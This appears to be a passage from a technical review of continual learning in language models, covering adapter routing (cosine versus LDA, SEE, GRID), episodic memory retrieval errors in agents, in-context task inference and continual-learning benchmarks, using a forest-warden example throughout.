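ContLoRA computes its final classifier from sums of this sort. For each class, it accumulates the averages of the features and of their products, which are enough to calculate the same classifier it would get by keeping every feature vector. The order of the tasks doesn't affect these sums, so learning winter can't overwrite what was stored about summer. However, the sums describe features from each picture's own adapter, whereas at test time ContLoRA blends the three adapters that seem most likely. The classifier therefore works on features unlike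 those it was built from, even when the right adapter is among the three. This may partly explain why including the right adapter more often did not always improve the answers in Heidari and colleagues' tests.

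## Choosing among stored adapters and memories in language models

The forest wardens might also use a language model to summarise patrol reports, answer visitors' questions and mark sightings as urgent or routine, and keep teaching it new jobs. If a request arrives without a job label, the model has the same problem as the camera's classifier and must infer which job the request belongs to.

The assistant can store what it learns in a separate adapter or learned prompt for each job, or in a text memory of past episodes that it searches at every new request. Adapters and learned prompts consist of trained numbers, while a text memory changes only what the model reads, not its weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents (programs in which a language model takes actions and sees the results), counts both approaches as continual learning. *Position* (2026) argues for combining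 them, with a working memory for the current context and a long-term memory around a pretrained core model.

### Routing a request to one adapter

Liu, Fang and He (2026), in *CoDe-LoRA*, trained language models on sequences of 4 and 15 text tasks, with one low-rank adapter per task. The simpler of their two routers works like the key lookup in image models:

1. After each task, it runs ten training texts through the frozen model, averages the resulting vectors and scales the average to length 1. This is the task's prototype.
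2. At test time, it turns the request into a vector in the same way and uses the one adapter whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity to it.
3. If even that similarity is below 0.75, it uses a shared adapter that has trained on every task.

Cosine similarity ignores how much each feature varies within a task. Suppose two features describe a request. The first reflects its length and has a standard deviation of 5 within every task, and the second reflects the kind of question and has a standard deviation of 0.5. Task A averages (10, 1) and task B averages (10, 3), which are at angles of 6° and 17° from the first axis. A short request from A, at (4, 1), is at an angle of 14°, so the router wrongly picks B.

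Liu and colleagues' main experiments use linear discriminant analysis (LDA) instead, which measures distances in units of the spread within tasks. On that scale, the short request is 1.2 units from A and 4.2 from B. LDA requires one average per task and one covariance matrix for all tasks, and they estimated both from 1,000 texts per task. The table shows how often each router chose the wrong adapter and how much this lowered accuracy compared with always using the right one. The last column is that drop divided by the share of wrong choices.

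| Router | Tasks | Wrong adapter | Accuracy lost | Loss per wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 4 | 2.03% | 1.43 points | 70 points |
| LDA | 4 | 0.15% | 0.10 points | 67 points |
| Cosine | 15 | 10.07% | 4.74 points | 47 points |
| LDA | 15 | 1.24% | 0.20 points | 16 points |

With four tasks, using the wrong adapter nearly always produced a wrong answer. One task is to judge whether reviews are positive, and the other three are to sort texts by topic. Each of those three has its own list of topics, so an adapter trained on one list presumably rarely answers with a topic from another.

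Several of the 15 tasks are closely related. The cosine router sent 22.7% of requests from MNLI, a dataset for judging how one sentence relates logically to another, to the adapter for RTE, whose task is much the same. This confusion is harmful because MNLI has three possible answers and RTE has two. Sending Yelp reviews to the adapter for Amazon reviews, which happened 5.1% of the time, probably does less harm. The router also confused unrelated tasks with similar texts, sending 6.9% of Yahoo questions, which the model should sort by topic, to an adapter for deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing.

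LDA's few remaining errors do little harm, as expected from the earlier argument about ideal selectors. LDA also needs little data. With ten texts per task, it chose correctly 94.2% of the time on the 15 tasks, compared with 93.3% for cosine similarity with a hundred texts per task.

Liu and colleagues also tested the shared adapter alone, without routing. It scored 65.0% on the 15 tasks, while separate adapters with the router scored 76.5%. A single model trained on all 15 tasks at once also scored 76.5%, so one model can learn them all, and the shared adapter's lower score comes from training on them in sequence.

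The shared adapter got some requests right that the chosen adapter got wrong. Picking the better of the two for every request would have added 4.7 points on the 4 tasks and 9.5 on the 15, but after twelve rounds of attempts Liu and colleagues had found no rule that could do this. With the best similarity threshold, the shared adapter was never used. Blending the two adapters' scores for each possible answer added 1.6 points on the 15 tasks with the cosine router but only 0.8 with LDA, so about half of the gain with the cosine router came from repairing routing errors.

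#### Mixing adapters

*Latent-LoRA* blends all its adapters instead of choosing one, weighting each by the probability of its task. It estimates these probabilities from the average of the request's input token embeddings. This average ignores word order, so "the fox chased the hare" and "the hare chased the fox" have the same average, but it is enough to tell tasks apart when they use different vocabulary.

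The same paper measures the effect of the weights alone. Using them, instead of simply adding up all the adapters, raised the average score from 33.3% to 48.6% on a varied set of 15 tasks and from 73.2% to 79.9% on a set of 15 classification tasks. *Latent-LoRA* notes that its router may fail to separate two sentiment tasks that differ only in subject matter. This failure should matter little if both tasks have the same rule.

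#### Routers that forget

A router that trains on each new task can forget how to recognise the old ones, as the selector for chest X-rays did. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) compares two routers on eight tasks, including summarising meetings, completing code and answering science questions. The accuracy of one router, a small network trained by gradient descent, fell by an average of 21.7% with each new task. Scores on some tasks dropped to zero because their requests went to the wrong adapters.

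The other router computes its weights from running sums, as ContLoRA does for its classifier. It chose correctly every time, but the final score was 55.7%, compared with 59.4% for training on all eight tasks at once, a gap that better routing could not close.

*SEE* (2025) removes the separate router. The model tries its adapters one at a time, from newest to oldest. With each adapter attached, it first outputs a marker that accepts or declines the request, and it stops at the first adapter that accepts. If none does, the original model answers. The order matters because only the newest adapter was trained to decline example requests from all the other tasks.

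Those examples were essential. With ten tasks and 10% of the earlier requests as examples, the routing F1 score was 99.8% and the task score was 66.2. Replacing the examples with the same number of unrelated instructions lowered the scores to 47.2% and 46.4. Both versions passed more than 99.5% of general-knowledge questions to the original model. Recognizing that a request belonged to none of the tasks was therefore easier than telling the stored tasks apart. If a returning task had a second adapter, this method would have the same problem as TPL.

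A large language model can also choose the adapter by reading the request and naming one of the options. *Macaron-V1* (2026) reports that the model chose correctly among four options for 99.1% of 6,448 requests. Most errors confused general chat with personal assistance, the two most similar options. The requests came from the adapters' training data, so accuracy on new requests may be lower.

### How far the image results carry over

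These routers choose correctly 90% to 100% of the time, while the prompt lookups for images were often right less than half the time. The main reason is probably that text requests contain instructions that help identify the task, and photographs don't. *SEE* attributes its success to the distinct patterns in different tasks' instructions. Liu and colleagues' requests also include a question, such as what the topic or sentiment of a paragraph is.

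Several findings from images also hold for text. Routers trained by gradient descent forget, stored examples of other tasks help to tell tasks apart, and confusion is most common between similar tasks. The harm from a wrong choice varies widely in both, but the largest losses are much greater for text.

The text benchmarks leave out the hardest case, in which two tasks have the same instruction and similar texts but different rules. For example, both wardens might ask "Is this sighting urgent?" and expect different answers. Each task also appears only once in these sequences, and the learner is given the task boundaries during training. The results therefore can't show whether a language model would recognise a returning task and train the right adapter.

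They also do not show what happens with hundreds of adapters. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) scaled a router to more than 1,500 adapters, but these came from existing collections, not one learner's history. When the collection included an adapter for the task, the method reached 101.2% of the score of a task oracle, which uses the adapter trained on that task, so that adapter is evidently not always the best one.

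### GRID: using all the prompts at once

Some methods for language models store a learned prompt for each task. Their reported forgetting is close to zero, but only because someone specifies which prompt to use. In *GRID*, Tiwari, Pal and colleagues (2025) tested what happens without that information, when the model receives all the stored prompts with every request.

The answers often stopped fitting the question. With Progressive Prompts, a question whose answer should have been "true" got the fragment "Fal", and a question about how two sentences relate got "4.0". Tiwari and colleagues distinguish label drift, in which the answer is a garbled or related label, from hallucination, in which the answer is unrelated to the task's labels. Part of the cause may be that the newest task was trained with the full set of prompts, so using the full set steers the model towards that task's kind of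 answer.

GRID keeps this arrangement but adds several steps:

1. For each new task, it selects a varied set of training examples.
2. It works out the type of task from the examples and labels, using fixed rules or a small language model, and replaces labels such as 0 and 1 with words such as "negative" and "positive".
3. It trains a new prompt while the old ones stay frozen.
4. It measures how strongly the new task's data would change each old prompt. It keeps the prompts with large gradients and merges the rest into a weighted average.
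5. At test time, it puts all the remaining prompts in front of the request and allows the model to output only words from the task's list of labels.

When a task recurs, step 4 would tend to make GRID merge the prompt that fits the task best, because a prompt that already solves a task should have a small gradient on that task's data. This does little harm if the new prompt learns the task as well as the old one did.

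Tiwari and colleagues removed the parts of GRID one after another. The table shows the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks by the end of the sequence, in percentage points, at each stage.

| Version | T5-large | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full GRID | −35 | −44 |
| Without merging prompts | −35 | −44 |
| Also without limiting the answers | −69 | −80 |
| Also without selected examples | −70 | −80 |
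| Without any of the parts | −70 | −81 |

Limiting the answers to the allowed labels accounts for nearly all of the improvement, so much of what looked like forgetting was a failure to answer in the right form. But the list of labels also helps identify the task. A list such as "entailment, neutral, contradiction" leaves little to infer about the kind of question. GRID avoids choosing a prompt per task, but it still needs the right list of labels for each request. Merging the prompts cut their storage to a third with no visible loss in performance.

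GRID's high average accuracy also needs careful interpretation. Tiwari and colleagues report 79.2% on T5-large, compared with 76.0% for Progressive Prompts. If these were final accuracies without task identities, the falls of 35 and 67 points would mean that both methods had started above 100%, so they must come from a different kind of evaluation, perhaps one made right after each task. In that case, GRID would end at about 44% on earlier tasks and Progressive Prompts at about 9%, which is still a large improvement but leaves a lot of forgetting.

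### Retrieving past episodes

An agent with a text memory stores each request along with what it did. When a new request arrives, it looks up the most similar old ones and reads them as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that the more a new request resembles a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembles the old output, which they call experience-following. Experience-following is useful only if the old output was right and still applies.

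In a test of the effect of memory quality, three agents started with the same memory, and what was added to it afterwards varied. One agent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network.

| What the agent stores | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every episode | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
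| Episodes that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Episodes whose output was correct | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, even though the hospital agent's memory grew from 100 records to more than 2,400. A wrong answer in memory becomes an example for the next similar request, and the wrong answer that results is stored too. The last row is an ideal case, because Xiong and colleagues checked the outputs against the true answers.

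#### Similar episodes that call for different actions

A correct record can also lead to the wrong response. Suppose the wardens' assistant once handled "visitor reports a fox near the campsite" by sending a patrol, and the new request is "visitor reports that the fox near the campsite has gone". The wording is nearly identical, but the assistant should now call the patrol back.

*STRATA* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) gives an example from ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. An agent that has to cool a metal retrieves instructions for heating one and carries them out. On one family of tasks, an agent with an ordinary memory scored −100, while an agent with no memory solved them outright.

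The STRATA system tries to prevent this by tagging each record. Its similarity score weights content at 40%, the goal at 25%, overlapping tags at 30% and shared words at 5%. For the request "cool tin", the records "heat tin" and "cool lead" each share one tag out of three, so the tags can't separate them, and the wording may favour "heat tin". STRATA therefore also links records with opposite actions. When it retrieves one, it shows the other with a warning not to confuse them.

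The warnings raised the average ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 96.7. However, the benchmark has only 23 tasks, so if a disastrous failure scores −100 and a success scores 100, fixing two tasks would account for nearly all of that gain. The links also come from a fixed list with two pairs of opposites, heat/cool and create/delete. The list would not help with sending and recalling a patrol until someone added that pair.

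Other work from 2026 describes the same error in different settings. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined coding problems that an agent solved without a memory but failed with one. Some failures began with a record that only superficially resembled the problem, and others with a habit that had worked before but violated the new task's requirements. *LifeMem* (2026) reports that a cluttered memory leads agents to retrieve irrelevant episodes, and reduces this by grouping episodes with similar steps. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that most systems give the agent a retrieved episode without checking that its actions and assumptions still apply.

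#### Deleting misleading records

Xiong and colleagues deleted stored records that had often led to poor results. When they judged the results against the true answers, the deletions raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged the results instead, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because its mistakes led to the deletion of useful records.

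Deleting records is risky when tasks return, because a record that misleads the assistant all winter may be right in summer. Deleting records that the agent has not used recently carries the same risk. Xiong and colleagues tested a changing stream by sorting the requests into three groups and presenting one group after another. Performance mostly stayed close to that on the unsorted stream, but no group came back, so the test could not show how much deleting a group's records would hurt performance when that group returned.

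### Identifying a task from examples in the context

A language model can also infer a task from a few examples in its context, without a stored module or any change to its weights. If the context includes "fox: alarm" and "deer: no alarm", the model can infer which warden is on duty. The examples serve the same purpose as recent labels and rewards do for a recurrent agent. By Bayes' rule, such examples can mislead even an ideal learner when they fit more than one rule equally well. Suppose the context also includes "hare: no alarm", and the next sighting is a lynx. "Alarm for foxes" and "alarm for predators" fit all three examples equally well, so the examples leave the relative probabilities of the two rules unchanged. If the model's earlier training made "alarm for predators" more probable, it will raise the alarm, whatever the warden meant. More labelled foxes and hares would not distinguish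 the two rules, but one labelled lynx would.

Retrieval can make examples ambiguous in another way. If the assistant searches its whole memory for sightings of deer, it will find some that the first warden labelled "no alarm" and some that the second labelled "alarm". The examples identify the current rule only if they come from the current task, so the assistant would have to infer the task before it could retrieve the examples meant to identify it. Retrieving the most recent examples instead works until the wardens change shifts, when those examples still follow the previous warden's rule.

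### Benchmarks for agents that keep learning

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) measures how much agents benefit from their own experience. In one of its six settings, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names. It scores higher if it needs fewer searches, so remembering what the tables contain helps. Halfway through, the table names and formats change, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

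Asawa and colleagues run every agent twice, once with its memory and once starting afresh for each question. The normalised gain is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{memory}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}.$$

An agent that averages 0.4 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%. The table gives the average gain over the six settings for two models from early 2026.

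| Memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Notes that the model writes for itself | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Retrieval of ten extracted memories (Mem0) | Not tested | 20.2% |
| A playbook updated after each question (ACE) | Not tested | 8.6% |

In Asawa and colleagues' results, keeping the whole history beat notes and the playbook, but retrieval with Mem0 did equally well on the same model, and the margins of error are as large as 9 points. These results only partly support their conclusion that keeping the whole history beats dedicated memory systems. Keeping everything preserves the order of events, which may help a model recognize outdated facts, but it is impossible once the history no longer fits in the context.

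Even the best agents achieved only a quarter of the possible gain. They often held on to early mistakes despite feedback, or relied too much on the latest questions. To separate these problems, Asawa and colleagues looked at the first question after each change in a setting, before the agent had any feedback on the new conditions. GPT-5.4 with its whole history gained almost nothing on these questions, so nearly all its benefit came from repeated practice under the same conditions.

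In the setting most like a recurring task, an agent monitors radio channels. Transmitters fall silent for long periods and then return, and the agent scores higher if it keeps the silent ones on its list. The best system learned to do this well. But the full set of channels never changes, so the agent only has to add to one list and never has to choose between two. A harder test would bring back an old database layout after the agent had learned a new one.
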